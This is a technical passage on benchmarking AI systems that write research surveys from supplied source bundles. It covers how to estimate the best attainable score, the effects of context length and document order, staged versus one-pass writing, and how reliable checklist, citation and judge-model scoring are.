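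If time is short, it is probably better to find a first source for an unsupported item than a second source for a supported one. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) examined science questions that take several steps to answer. When less than 40% of the sentences in a model's partial answers had support, accuracy was 30.6% if the search had covered under 80% of the steps and 66.7% if it had covered at least 80%. When at least 60% of the sentences had support, accuracy was 66.5% with the lower coverage and 85.9% with the higher. Some questions may be harder both to cover and to answer, so missing steps may not explain the whole difference.

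### Estimating the attainable ceiling

Zhang and colleagues ran the original surveys through their grading system. The surveys scored 96.1% overall, which the paper calls "a reliable upper bound". This shows that the judge usually recognises a checklist item when it appears in a text, but it doesn't show how high a model could score. Each checklist came from the survey being graded, so the survey was bound to score well. A model has only the cited papers, which may not contain everything in the survey.

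Survey authors also add their own judgements, such as that one family of methods is easier to use than another, and they may fill a table with details they got from the original researchers. If such a statement becomes a checklist item, a writer can't get it from the bundle. Without tracing the items, we can't tell how common this is in *DeepSynth-Eval*, so its ceiling could be near 96% or far below it.

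To trace an item, an evaluator finds the survey sentence it came from and opens the paper cited there. If that paper states the fact, the evaluator records the passage. If not, the evaluator searches the rest of the bundle, because another paper may state it. A language model can do the first pass, but a person should check a sample of both the matches it reports and the items it fails to match, because false matches make the ceiling too high and overlooked passages make it too low.

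If $w_i$ is the weight of item $i$ in the score, and $s_i$ is 1 when the bundle supports the item and 0 when it doesn't, the ceiling is

$$C = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose a checklist has 200 items of equal weight, and tracing gives these results:

| Result of tracing | Items |
|---|---|
| A passage states the fact | 130 |
| The fact follows from several passages together | 20 |
| The paper containing the fact is missing from the bundle | 30 |
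| The item is the survey authors' own judgement | 20 |

The bundle supports 150 of the 200 items, so a report that relies only on the bundle can score at most 75%. Suppose a model's report covers 72 items, for a score of 36%. If six of those were unsupported items that the model already knew, it used the bundle to cover at most 66 of the 150 supported items, or 44%. The raw score counts all 128 missed items against the model, although the bundle couldn't have supplied 44 of them.

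The judge's mistakes lower the best measurable score a little further. If the judge fails to recognise 4% of correct items, even a perfect writer would score 72% here. Calculating the ceiling also requires the benchmark's own scoring rule. *DeepSynth-Eval* can award full marks for a group of items before a report has covered all of them, so one unsupported item doesn't always lower the best possible score.

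Tracing every item takes a lot of work, since *DeepSynth-Eval* has about 19,000 of them, but a random sample can be used to estimate the ceiling. If the bundles support 225 out of 300 sampled items, the estimated ceiling is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 70% to 80%. The sample should include items from all the surveys, because items from one survey often depend on the same missing papers.

A list of gold documents is a weaker basis for a ceiling. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) points out that the share of questions whose annotated facts are all present is an upper bound only if the annotations are exhaustive and every fact is necessary. If the same fact appears in an unlabelled document, a writer can legitimately exceed that bound.

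Building the reference bundle is easier if each checklist item is linked to its sources from the start. *CoverageBench* (2026) links each item to all the documents known to contain it, for 334 topics. *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026) stores source identifiers with each item and has a separate field for unsupported claims. With records like these, an evaluator can recalculate the ceiling whenever a document is added or lost.

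Some published results are hard to interpret because the highest coverage the reference bundle allows is unknown. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025) gave the systems it tested the important references from human-written examples, either all of them or only those on arXiv. Coverage was up to 1.62 times as high as with ordinary search but still far from complete. The paper concludes that AI systems struggle to include important facts even when they have good sources. That may well be true, but coverage would also be incomplete if the bundle lacked some of the facts.

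### Missing papers and date limits

Some cited papers are behind paywalls or exist only in print, so a bundle based on a bibliography is rarely complete. *STRUCTSURVEY* (Pedinotti and Santus, 2026) uses 33 surveys from the ACL Anthology, each with at least 70% of its references publicly available in the Anthology or on arXiv. The surveys have 109 references on average, so one of average length could qualify with about 33 papers missing. A survey that draws on linguistics journals or books would probably be missing more references than one about recent language models.

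Pedinotti and Santus found candidate surveys by keyword search, which can let in the wrong kind of paper. One of the 33 instead describes a dataset for conversational recommendation. The search probably picked it up because its title contains "review-driven". Reading the list of titles would have caught this.

A bundle may include a paper without its full text. Pedinotti and Santus used only abstracts, to save money and to treat the two systems they compared alike. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) built its collection from 63 papers and everything they cite, 1,062 documents in all, but only 656 have full text. The others have a title, an abstract and a snippet. Many checklist items concern details that abstracts often omit, such as the size of a dataset. An evaluator should therefore trace items to the text the writer will receive, or the estimated ceiling will be too high.

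The request should also give the survey's cutoff date. A survey from early 2024 can't cite papers from 2025, but a newer model may know about them and include them when asked for "recent advances", and it would then be penalised for covering the wrong period. When Zhang and colleagues tested commercial research agents, they allowed only the survey's references and told the agents to ignore anything published after the survey.

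Even old papers can change, because authors post revised versions of preprints. The version an evaluator downloads today may have different results from the one used for the survey. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* identifies its frozen collection by a hash, a short code computed from the contents. The articles can't be redistributed, so the paper provides a script for rebuilding the collection, and others can use the hash to check whether they have the same text.

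### The bias of one expert's selection

A bibliography reflects one team's view of what matters. Pedinotti and Santus restricted their systems to the papers cited in the human survey, which made the comparison fair but meant that a system couldn't get credit for choosing better ones. This isn't a serious problem for a test of synthesis alone, since the system doesn't choose the papers anyway.

The checklist is the bigger worry because two experts given the same 100 papers might emphasise different things. If the checklist comes from a survey that emphasises accuracy, a good report that emphasises cost will lose marks for what it leaves out. *DeepSynth-Eval* reduces this problem for the structure of a report by including the survey's classification scheme in the request, but it gives no such guidance for the other checklist items, which average 128.2 per task.

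One remedy is to combine the bibliographies of two or more surveys of the same topic and give more weight to the items they share. Another is to audit the checklist. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) instructs its auditor to flag any item that covers only part of a larger set, such as one step of a procedure. The auditor then searches for the complete set independently, to avoid being anchored by the draft.

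New items also need sources. If an audit added 20 items to the 200 in the example above and the bundle supported only five of the new ones, the ceiling would fall from 75% to about 70%. The evaluator would then have to add documents to the bundle or report the lower ceiling alongside the scores.

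## Giving the bundle to the writer

A bundle can support every item on the checklist and still be too long for the writer's context window. In *DeepSynth-Eval*, the papers behind many of the tasks add up to more than a million words. Zhang and colleagues note that most mainstream models could take fewer than 256,000 tokens at once and only a few could take a million. English text averages about 1.3 tokens per word, so many of these bundles wouldn't fit even in the million-token models.

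Something therefore has to shorten the documents or choose among them before the writer starts, which brings back the retrieval that an oracle test is meant to remove. If a summary leaves out a fact, the writer loses the mark for it, just as if a search engine had missed the paper. Zhang and colleagues' January 2026 preprint defined the oracle context as the full text of the cited papers, but in its experiments every writer started from a summary of each paper.

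### Ways of shortening a bundle

If the full text fits in the writer's context window, the evaluator can provide all of it without first deciding what matters. How well this works depends on the model. Choubey, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data*, present HERB, a set of questions about a fictional software company whose records include chat messages, meeting transcripts and code changes. They gave each model all the records for one product, then had an agent built on the same model search those records. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 76.55 when it read everything and 41.86 when it had to search. Llama 3.1 405B, the weaker model at reading everything, scored 18.20 that way and 35.27 when it searched, so it did better with less text.

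When there is far more text, even a strong model can do better with a selection. In *MSRS*, Phanse, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a whole collection of science fiction stories, about 960,000 tokens, and asked questions about individual stories. Its answers scored an average of 61.3 with the whole collection, 70.6 with eight chapters picked by a good retriever, and 76.7 with only the chapters of the right story. Providing the full text is probably a good choice when it fits comfortably within the model's context limit, but a poor one when it comes close to that limit.

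Measuring how much selection lowers the score requires using the same documents in both conditions, as HERB does. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* compares reading all the gold articles plus 20 distractors, about 58,000 tokens, with retrieving passages from 609 articles. A lower score in the retrieval condition could come from the larger collection as well as from the selection.

Summaries include every source but lose detail, which lowers the maximum coverage a writer can reach. In the earlier example, the bundle supported 150 of 200 checklist items. If the summaries preserved only 110 of those, the maximum would fall from 75% to 55%. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many items their summaries preserved, so we don't know how much of the lost coverage in their results was due to the writers.

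Abstracts are already summaries, and the details they omit may not matter for some tasks. *Abstracts or full text?* (2026) describes an earlier system that summarized biomedical papers for the public. Its summaries were more factually accurate when it worked from abstracts than from full papers. But a survey checklist covers much more than the main findings, which are all a lay summary needs.

Truncation, or cutting text by a fixed rule, takes little compute and treats every model alike. DeR²'s 30,000-character limit keeps the first and last 15,000 characters of a longer text. The description in *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* doesn't specify whether the limit applies to each document or to the whole set. If it applied to the whole set, most models would have seen little more than the start of one paper and the end of another. Even if it applied to each document, the rule suits theoretical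 papers badly, because the opening is mostly introduction, the end may be mostly references, and the derivation is often in the middle.

The writer can also open papers as it needs them. In one test in *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a benchmark for finding papers that could inspire new research, an agent could read a paper or just one section of it. Each read was limited to 12,000 characters, about 41% of the text of a typical paper, and reads counted towards the same five-round budget as searches. Opening papers gives the writer details that a summary would lose, but the score then depends partly on which papers it opens. An evaluator who logs these choices can at least tell whether the writer opened the source of a missing fact.

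Choosing too few documents lowers scores more when the facts are widely spread. Phanse and colleagues had GPT-4o pick the single most relevant document for each question. On questions about the stories, DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 69.85 with all the relevant chapters to 57.41 with one. On questions about meetings, it fell only from 53.52 to 49.70.

### Order and length

Models sometimes use a document less well because of where it appears in the prompt. *Mixing Matters* (2026) tests this with ten versions of each prompt that differ only in where the gold document sits among nine distractors. It also runs each prompt without the gold document, to measure how often the model can answer anyway, and with the gold document alone, to check whether it can answer at all. Shuffling the distractors changed average accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points.

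For recent large models, the position of a document has little effect on short answers. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed one gold document at five positions among 20. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 6.8 for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Chance alone would produce some gap, because the measure subtracts the lowest score from the highest. DeepSeek-V4's gap was 2.7 points in English but 6.2 in Arabic. Li and colleagues also report that position has almost no effect on models that reason at length before answering.

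Reports may be more sensitive to document order, because the writer has to choose what to include from many documents. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) cites a study of social media posts sorted by dialect, in which the summaries could favour whichever group came first. If the original survey numbers its references in order of appearance, keeping that order in the bundle also puts papers on the same topic together, which can reveal part of the survey's outline. It is safer to shuffle the documents, use the same few random orders for every writer and average the scores.

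A longer input can lower a model's score even when the model finds everything it needs. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put filler text between the facts of a problem and the question. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B still recited the problem word for word in 970 of 1,000 cases, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than with the short version.

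This effect varies greatly between models. When the filler was 30,000 tokens of blank space, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell by 1.0 point for GPT-4o and by 67.6 points for Claude 3.5. Claude's resulting accuracy of 14.6% is below the 25% expected from guessing, so many of its responses probably contained no usable answer. These models are now old, so an evaluator should measure the effect on the current writer.

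As a partial remedy, Du and colleagues had GPT-4o copy out the relevant evidence and then answer from the copy alone, which raised its score by up to 4% on a long-context benchmark. A writer that takes notes before drafting does something similar.

### One pass or several steps

Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of writing a survey from the same summaries. In the one-pass workflow, the model received the request, the instructions about structure, and all the summaries, each with a citation number. It wrote the whole survey in a single response.

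In the staged workflow, the model first planned the survey from the summaries and turned the plan into a list of sections. For each section, it selected the most important papers, consulted their full text, took notes and wrote the section with the plan and the earlier sections in view. Finally, it edited the combined draft.

The table shows scores in percent, first for one pass and then for the staged workflow. "Structure" covers checklist items about required tables and classification schemes. "Precision" is the share of mentioned checklist items that a report gets right.

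| Model | Overall | Structure | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.3 → 33.3 | 36.1 → 26.2 | 85.5 → 95.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.8 → 35.5 | 23.3 → 27.5 | 79.9 → 92.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.4 → 30.4 | 27.0 → 27.0 | 79.8 → 91.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.3 → 17.3 | 11.4 → 16.0 | 69.5 → 90.1 |

All four models scored higher overall and made fewer mistakes with the staged workflow, but their reports still left out most of the checklist. For Qwen3-235B, the share of items the report got wrong fell from 5.9% to 2.3%, while the share it left out fell only from 70.5% to 67.5%.

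A fault in the last phase also lowered GPT-5.2's staged score. Instead of returning the full edited survey, the model often replaced whole sections with a note that the content was unchanged from the draft. Zhang and colleagues excluded these outputs, which left 59 of the 96 tasks and raised the score from 33.3 to 37.0. This moved GPT-5.2 from below Qwen3-235B to above it.

Neither figure is a fair measure of GPT-5.2's writing. The score of 33.3 penalises it for sections it wrote but then failed to copy. The score of 37.0 covers only 59 tasks, unlike the other scores in the table, and the paper gives no one-pass score for those tasks. The averages imply that GPT-5.2 scored about 27 on the excluded tasks, even with sections missing. Grading the unedited drafts for all 96 tasks would have been better.

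### Did planning help?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that "plan-then-write" workflows significantly outperform writing in one pass. The staged workflow did score higher, but only it had access to the full papers, so the experiment can't show that planning was the reason. Recovering details that the summaries had dropped might account for the whole gain.

The one-pass prompt also includes an instruction to work out the survey's structure before writing, so both approaches involve planning. Only the staged prompt includes an instruction to pay more attention to recent papers. Writing one section at a time also gives the model room for a longer report, which matters when most lost marks come from omissions.

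Two more runs would help separate these causes. In one, the staged workflow would plan and write section by section but receive only the summaries. If it still beat the one-pass workflow, access to the full papers couldn't be the explanation. In the other, a one-pass writer would receive the summaries plus the notes that a staged run had taken from the full papers. If that closed most of the gap, access would be the likelier cause. This wouldn't separate the causes perfectly, because the choice of notes would still reflect the staged run's plan.

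The abstract also credits the staged workflow with "improving adherence to complex structural constraints". That is true of the two Qwen models, but DeepSeek-V3.2's structure score didn't change and GPT-5.2's fell by 9.9 points. The missing sections probably don't explain the fall, since GPT-5.2 scored only 28.4 on structure in the 59 valid tasks. The prompts may explain it. The one-pass writer is given the full list of structural instructions, but in the published templates for the staged workflow, the prompts for writing sections and for final editing contain only what the plan has passed on. If the plan leaves out a required table, no later step would restore it.

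DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the summaries for every model and also judged the reports. Sharing the summaries keeps the comparison between writers fair, since they all start from the same text. But the one-pass scores measure how well a model writes from DeepSeek's summaries, and a better summariser might raise them all. It is unclear whether DeepSeek-V3.2 also took the notes in the staged workflow. If it did, that workflow tested even less of each model's own reading.

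### What writers still get wrong

Writers leave things out even when they get a short bundle that contains the answer. In the August 2025 MSRS study, two annotators checked 40 answers that models wrote from only the relevant documents. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the 20 answers about stories, and GPT-4o wrote the 20 about meetings.

| Problem | Stories | Meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Many minor details missing | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
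| Many major details missing | 0 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Invented content | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Question misunderstood | 0 of 20 | up to 3 of 20 |
| Too general or vague | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The prompt's required length of 200 to 300 words doesn't seem to explain the omissions. The reference summaries for the meetings averaged only 185 tokens, or roughly 140 words, so GPT-4o had room for everything in a typical one. The rates are rough because there were so few answers. Seven out of 20, for example, is 35%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 59%.

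Reasoning models did better on the same task. GPT-5 scored 81.1 on stories and 60.8 on meetings, compared with 69.9 and 53.7 for the best models without extended reasoning. The annotators didn't check GPT-5's answers, so we can't tell whether it left out fewer details or improved in some other way.

The questions in HERB, from June 2025, require more inference. Given only the evidence linked to each question, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 85.76 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 76.92. Choubey and colleagues then examined 50 zero-scoring answers from each model.

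| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reasoning | 32 | 24 |
| Only part of the evidence used | 16 | 11 |
| No answer | 2 | 15 |

Most of the reasoning errors concerned earlier releases of a product. Both models tended to assume that people discussing an old document had helped to create it. The models also often got counting questions wrong because they used only part of the evidence. To find the customer with the most active bugs, for example, a model has to collect all reported bugs, remove the fixed ones and add back any that someone reopened. The models counted the reopened bugs and ignored those that nobody had ever fixed.

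When DeepSeek-R1 gave no answer, it had sometimes used up its output limit on reasoning and sometimes stated that the evidence was insufficient. A higher limit might fix the first problem but not the second, so an evaluator should count them separately. HERB's breakdown covers only complete failures. An answer with half the correct names would score above zero and be left out, so the breakdown doesn't measure how common partial omissions are.

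Developers of models released in 2026 don't appear to have published scores on MSRS or HERB, and the DeepSynth-Eval results stop at GPT-5.2. Current models may make fewer of these errors.

Small models can do much worse. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on questions it couldn't answer alone. When given passages containing the answer, the model got 14.6% right, or about 21% if correct answers with extra words are counted. Pandey found the passages by searching for the answer text, so some may not have supported the answer. Still, anyone using a small model to summarise papers or take notes for a larger writer should check a sample of its output against the originals.

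## Scoring the report

A writer with a good bundle can still leave facts out, get them wrong, cite sources that don't support them or arrange them badly. No single number measures all four faults, so most benchmarks combine a checklist score, a citation check and a judgement of how well the report is organised. A judge model usually makes the individual decisions.

### Checklist scores

In the simplest version, $x_i$ is 1 if the report gets item $i$ right and 0 otherwise, and coverage is the average over all $N$ items:

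$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i$$

Some items matter more than others, and some faults deserve a penalty. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchRubrics*, had people write 2,593 items for 101 research requests and give each one a weight $w_i$ between −5 and 5. Items with negative weights describe faults. The judge decides whether the report meets each item fully ($m_i = 1$), partly ($m_i = 0.5$) or not at all ($m_i = 0$), and the score is

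$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{w_i > 0} w_i}$$

One of their examples is about the effects of social media. A report earns 5 points for covering at least five areas of society and 3 for discussing regulation, and loses 4 for making sweeping claims about mental health without citations. Suppose a report meets the first item, misses the second and partly meets the third. Its score is (5 + 0 − 2)/8 = 0.375. If the judge can only answer yes or no and treats "partly" as "no", the penalty disappears and the score rises to 5/8 = 0.625.

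Zhang and colleagues penalise errors in *DeepSynth-Eval* without using negative items. Each checklist item earns +1 if the report states it correctly, 0 if the report leaves it out and −1 if the report gets it wrong. The items come in groups, such as ten representative methods. For group $k$, the judge adds up the rewards to get $S_k$, divides by a threshold $\theta_k$ and caps the result at 1:

$$\text{Score}_k = \min\left(1, \frac{S_k}{\theta_k}\right)$$

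With a threshold of 8, a report that describes seven methods correctly and one wrongly gets (7 − 1)/8 = 0.75. The benchmark then takes a weighted average over the groups. The table compares this report with three others on the same ten items. Precision again counts only the items that the report mentions.

| Correct | Wrong | Absent | Coverage | Precision | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 70% | 87.5% | 0.75 |
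| 6 | 0 | 4 | 60% | 100% | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0 | 2 | 80% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 90% | 90% | 1.00 |

The cap gives a report full marks for covering most of a group and nothing extra for completing it. This is reasonable for a list of representative methods, because a good survey may omit two of them. It is less suitable when every item is essential, as with a drug's side effects. The cap also means that some errors don't lower the score. A report with nine correct items and one wrong one gets full marks, so a reader who sees only the score won't know about the mistake.

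The penalty discourages guessing. Below the cap, if a writer has probability $p$ of getting an item right, including it changes the group's total by $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$ on average, so the expected total rises only if the item is more likely right than wrong. Under plain coverage, a guess could never lower the score. The formula has no lower limit, so a group with one correct item and three wrong ones scores −0.25. But the penalty applies only to items on the checklist, so a writer can invent a dataset that the checklist doesn't mention without losing points.

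The first two rows of the table show why an evaluator should publish coverage and precision alongside the score. Both reports score 0.75, but one contains an error and the other contains less information. Precision alone can also mislead, since a report with only one item has 100% precision if that item is correct. In the staged workflow described earlier, Qwen3-235B beat GPT-5.2 on the overall score but not on precision. GPT-5.2's missing sections didn't lower its precision.

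### Support from cited sources

Checklists don't measure whether a reader could verify the report. For that, benchmarks use two ratios, which Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, define roughly as follows:

$$\text{Citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their claim}}{\text{all citations}}$$

$$\text{Citation recall} = \frac{\text{claims that their citations fully support}}{\text{all claims}}$$

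Benchmarks calculate citation precision and recall differently. In the one that Hwang and colleagues examine, partial support counts towards precision but not recall. *DeepScholar-Bench* calls recall "claim coverage" and calculates it by sentence. It also accepts a source cited one sentence earlier or later, which raises the scores of writers that put one citation at the end of a passage. Two benchmarks' figures for "citation recall" may therefore not be comparable.

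A report can also get a high citation score because it contains few claims. Sharma and colleagues report that Gemini's research agent produced 111 citations with 81% accuracy, while Perplexity's produced 31 with 90% accuracy. Gemini's agent therefore produced about 90 accurate citations and 21 inaccurate ones, compared with about 28 and 3 for Perplexity's.

A claim can also be false even when its cited source supports it. In *DREAM*, Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) took 15 true claims with supporting sources and wrote a false version of each, with a source that supported it. They then replaced a growing share of the true claims with the false ones. The citation score from an existing benchmark, DeepResearch Bench, stayed flat even when every claim was false. Their factuality score, which is based on a search for independent evidence, fell steadily.

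This is a serious problem for research agents on the open web, but a smaller one in an oracle test, because the evaluator chose the sources and can leave out unreliable ones. The main question there is whether the report is faithful to the bundle. A checker that searches the live web could wrongly mark down an accurate summary of a paper that later research has contradicted.

### Organisation in pairs

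It is hard to define a correct structure for a report, so *DeepScholar-Bench* has the judge compare two texts. The judge sees a generated report and one written by people on the same topic, and picks the better organised. Its instructions are to consider logical structure, paragraph cohesion and clarity, and to ignore breadth, depth and the accuracy of citations. To reduce any preference for whichever text comes first, the benchmark also varies their order. The score is a win rate:

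$$\text{Organisation} = \frac{\text{wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

The half point for ties isn't explicit in the paper, but it fits the published figures, in which the human texts score 0.500. OpenAI's research agent scored 0.857, so the judge usually preferred the organisation of its reports to that of the human texts. The same reports contained only 39.2% of the key facts.

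### Metrics that an oracle context satisfies by construction

Some benchmarks also score the sources a report uses. In an oracle test, those scores mostly measure the evaluator's choice of sources, and averaging them with the other scores makes the writer look much better than it is. *DeepScholar-Bench*, from August 2025, gives enough detail to calculate how much better.

Each of its 63 tasks supplies the abstract of a computer science paper and asks for the related-work section. The checklist of nuggets comes from the paper's own related-work section. A language model also decides which of that section's references are essential. In the main oracle condition, the system receives all the essential references instead of search results. In the ordinary condition, it searches arXiv. GPT-4.1 filters the sources and Claude Opus 4 writes the text.

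Besides organisation, nugget coverage and the two citation measures, the benchmark has three metrics for the sources. Relevance rate is the average relevance of each source, as graded by the judge. For a set of sources $S$ and a set of essential references $E$, reference coverage is

$$RC = \frac{|S \cap E|}{|E|}$$

Document importance compares how often other papers cite the sources in $S$ with how often they cite $S^*$, the references in the human-written section:

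$$DI = \min\left(\frac{\text{median citations of } S}{\text{median citations of } S^*},\ 1\right)$$

The overall score is the geometric mean of all seven metrics, which is the seventh root of their product.

| Metric | arXiv search | All oracle references |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | .698 | .778 |
| Nugget coverage | .307 | .528 |
| Relevance rate | .610 | .680 |
| Reference coverage | .152 | 1.000 |
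| Document importance | .009 | .822 |
| Citation precision | .944 | .941 |
| Claim coverage | .895 | .828 |
| Geometric mean of seven | .286 | .782 |

The average rises from .286 to .782, which looks like a huge improvement. But reference coverage is 1.000 because the evaluators supplied the references, and document importance is high because those references are the ones that human experts cited. Without these two metrics, the geometric means are

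$$(.698 \times .307 \times .610 \times .944 \times .895)^{1/5} = (.1104)^{1/5} = .644$$

$$(.778 \times .528 \times .680 \times .941 \times .828)^{1/5} = (.2176)^{1/5} = .737$$

The gain shrinks from .496 to .093. The seven-metric average grew by a factor of about 2.7, of which the two supplied metrics account for a factor of 2.5 and the other five for only 1.1.

Document importance has the largest effect because a geometric mean is very sensitive to values near zero. Doubling document importance alone, from .009 to .018, would raise the seven-metric average by about 10%, as much as the changes in the other five metrics combined.

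Relevance rate belongs with the supplied metrics too, since the judge assesses each source against the human-written section that the oracle references came from. Removing it as well gives averages of .65 with arXiv search and .75 with oracle references, and most of the remaining gain comes from nugget coverage. Citation precision barely changed and claim coverage fell, so the oracle references didn't make the reports easier to verify.

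Even the gain in nugget coverage depends on which search tool the oracle is compared with. Coverage was .307 with arXiv search and .444 with parallel.ai, a commercial search service. The oracle's .528 is 22 points higher than arXiv search and 8 points higher than parallel.ai.

Tavily, another ordinary search service, produced the best organisation score (.929), beating the oracle references. It's unclear why. Tavily's sources don't seem to be easier to organise in general, because with Llama 4 as the writer they produced the lowest organisation score of any condition (.111). With Claude as the writer, the Tavily reports had much weaker citation support than the oracle reports (.578 against .828 on claim coverage). Averaging the two metrics would hide this trade-off.

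### How reliable is the judge?

All these scores depend on the judge, so benchmarks compare some of its decisions with people's. In *DeepScholar-Bench*, the judge agreed with the majority of human annotators on 71% of organisation comparisons, 83% of decisions about whether a nugget was vital, and 66% about whether a reference was essential.

The first two figures may be based on very few cases. Every percentage in the published breakdown for organisation is a multiple of one seventh, so there may have been only seven comparisons. If the judge agreed on five of the seven, the 95% interval would run from about 36% to 92%. The percentages for nuggets are consistent with a sample of only 12.

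The sample for references was larger, with over 130 annotations, but 66% agreement is weak when guessing would give about 50%. The judge rejected almost half of the references that people considered essential. Its list determined which references went into the bundle for the oracle test, so the highest attainable nugget coverage may have been below 100%.

The 83% also measures agreement on whether a nugget is important, not on whether a report contains it. A second validation in the same paper found 70% agreement on whether a report contains a nugget. It also found 72% agreement on nugget importance and 82% on reference importance, which differ from the first validation's figures by 11 and 16 points. Nugget coverage scores also depended on the judge. Different judges' scores for five systems were closely correlated on most metrics, but the correlation between GPT-4o and Llama 4 on nugget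 coverage was only .41.

Even unbiased mistakes by the judge distort a comparison. If a report truly covers a share $c$ of the items, and the judge misses a share $a$ of the items that are present and wrongly accepts a share $b$ of those that are absent, the measured coverage is

$$c' = c(1 - a) + (1 - c)b$$

With both error rates at 10%, a report with 30% coverage scores 34% and one with 50% coverage scores 50%. The measured difference is 16 points, while the true difference is 20. Adding more items makes the scores less noisy but doesn't correct this four-point error.

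#### Planted errors

Another way to test a judge is to plant errors in known places. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) uses 200 pairs of reports that differ only in one passage, where a model introduced a fault such as an unsupported claim or a missing piece of evidence. Two annotators checked every pair. Each judge scored the two versions separately and passed a pair if it gave the original a higher score. The best judge, GPT-5.3-Codex, passed 47.5% of the pairs, compared with 38.0% for GPT-5.4 and 35.0% for Claude Opus 4.7.

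These results show that an overall quality score misses many serious faults. The judges were not necessarily worse than a coin flip, because a tie counted as a failure and a single bad passage may not change the score of a long report. Judging the text in smaller pieces, with explicit criteria, raised GPT-5.4's result to 55.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 32.5% to 56.9%. The smaller pieces helped most with missing evidence and incomplete coverage. Faults that concern the whole text, such as drifting off topic, were easier to detect in the full report. An evaluator could therefore check facts passage by passage and then have the judge read the whole report once for relevance and structure.

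Ben Avraham and colleagues found similar blind spots in DeepResearch Bench's quality scores. They wrote ten pairs of equally fluent reports, with deliberate flaws such as circular arguments in one report of each pair. The flawed versions scored only about 9% lower on average, and several scored higher than the sound ones. On 20 questions about changing events, reports based on nearly year-old knowledge scored practically the same for comprehensiveness as current ones (50.04 against 50.02).

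*DREAM*'s own metrics detected both problems, as they were designed to. Its comparison of checklist items is more useful. For a question about the legal status of TikTok, the DeepResearch Bench item requires the report to give the deadline for selling the company's US operations, so an outdated date satisfies it. The *DREAM* item requires the date January 23, 2026. Items in an oracle test should also state the fact that the bundle supports, so that the judge doesn't have to know it.

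#### Writing items that a judge can apply

Sharma and colleagues found that judges agreed with people much more on yes-or-no decisions than when partial credit was allowed. Agreement, measured by macro-F1 (an average of accuracy-like scores across the possible verdicts), was .72–.76 with two verdicts and .53–.57 with three. Huang and colleagues also found higher agreement with two verdicts for all three judges they tested. Part of the difference arises because it's easier to agree by chance when there are fewer options. Yes-or-no items are probably still better, but they shouldn't merge "absent" with "wrong". The judge can instead decide whether the report mentions the item and, if so, whether it is correct.

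In Sharma and colleagues' tests, adding short examples to the checklist items raised agreement by 1 to 3 points, while having a language model expand the items lowered it by about 20 points. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying criteria without human labels made judges agree more with each other but not with people. Agreement among judges is therefore not enough to show that a checklist works.

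Giving the judge a reference text has mixed effects. In *RAVEL* (2026), a high-quality reference improved the judge's agreement with people more than any other part of the set-up. But *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect depended on the model. When judges compared the structure of scientific surveys, a reference raised Qwen3-Max's agreement with experts from 71% to 82% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 42% to 31%. Evaluators therefore have to test the exact combination of judge and prompt that the benchmark will use.

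#### What human agreement can show

People disagree about reports too, which limits how well any judge can do. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a judge agreed with individual experts on 68% of comparisons between research reports, and the experts agreed with each other on 58%. Agreement was higher in *FinResearchBench II* (2026), which used narrower questions. On 4,052 checklist decisions about financial reports, judges agreed with experts 84.8% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 81.1% of the time. The experts also disagreed on 60% of the items that split the three judges. Items that divide both groups may be ambiguous, and an evaluator can rewrite or drop them.

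Human labels can show how often a judge is right only if people assign them without seeing the judge's answer. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), people rated 97.5% of a judge's decisions as reasonable, but they had first seen its score and explanation. Accepting a plausible explanation is much easier than reaching the same verdict alone.

The human labels used to validate a metric also have to be about the same quality that the metric scores. Hwang and colleagues conclude that asking experts which report they prefer works for ranking whole systems but not for validating a single metric. An expert may prefer a report for its clarity even if its citations are worse. To validate a coverage score, people should mark which checklist items each report contains.

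### Good reports that don't match the reference

A checklist drawn from one expert's text is biased toward that expert's choices, and even a perfect judge can't correct that bias. For example, one survey might group language model tests by the ability they measure, such as mathematics or coding, while an equally good survey might group them by format, such as multiple choice or open-ended questions.

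Zhang and colleagues state the required structure in the request, which is fair to every writer. But the score then measures how well the writer follows a given structure, not whether it could have devised a good one.

The threshold in their scoring rule allows for some differences in content, because a writer can leave out two of ten methods without losing marks, but it doesn't help a writer that covers four equally good methods from outside the list.

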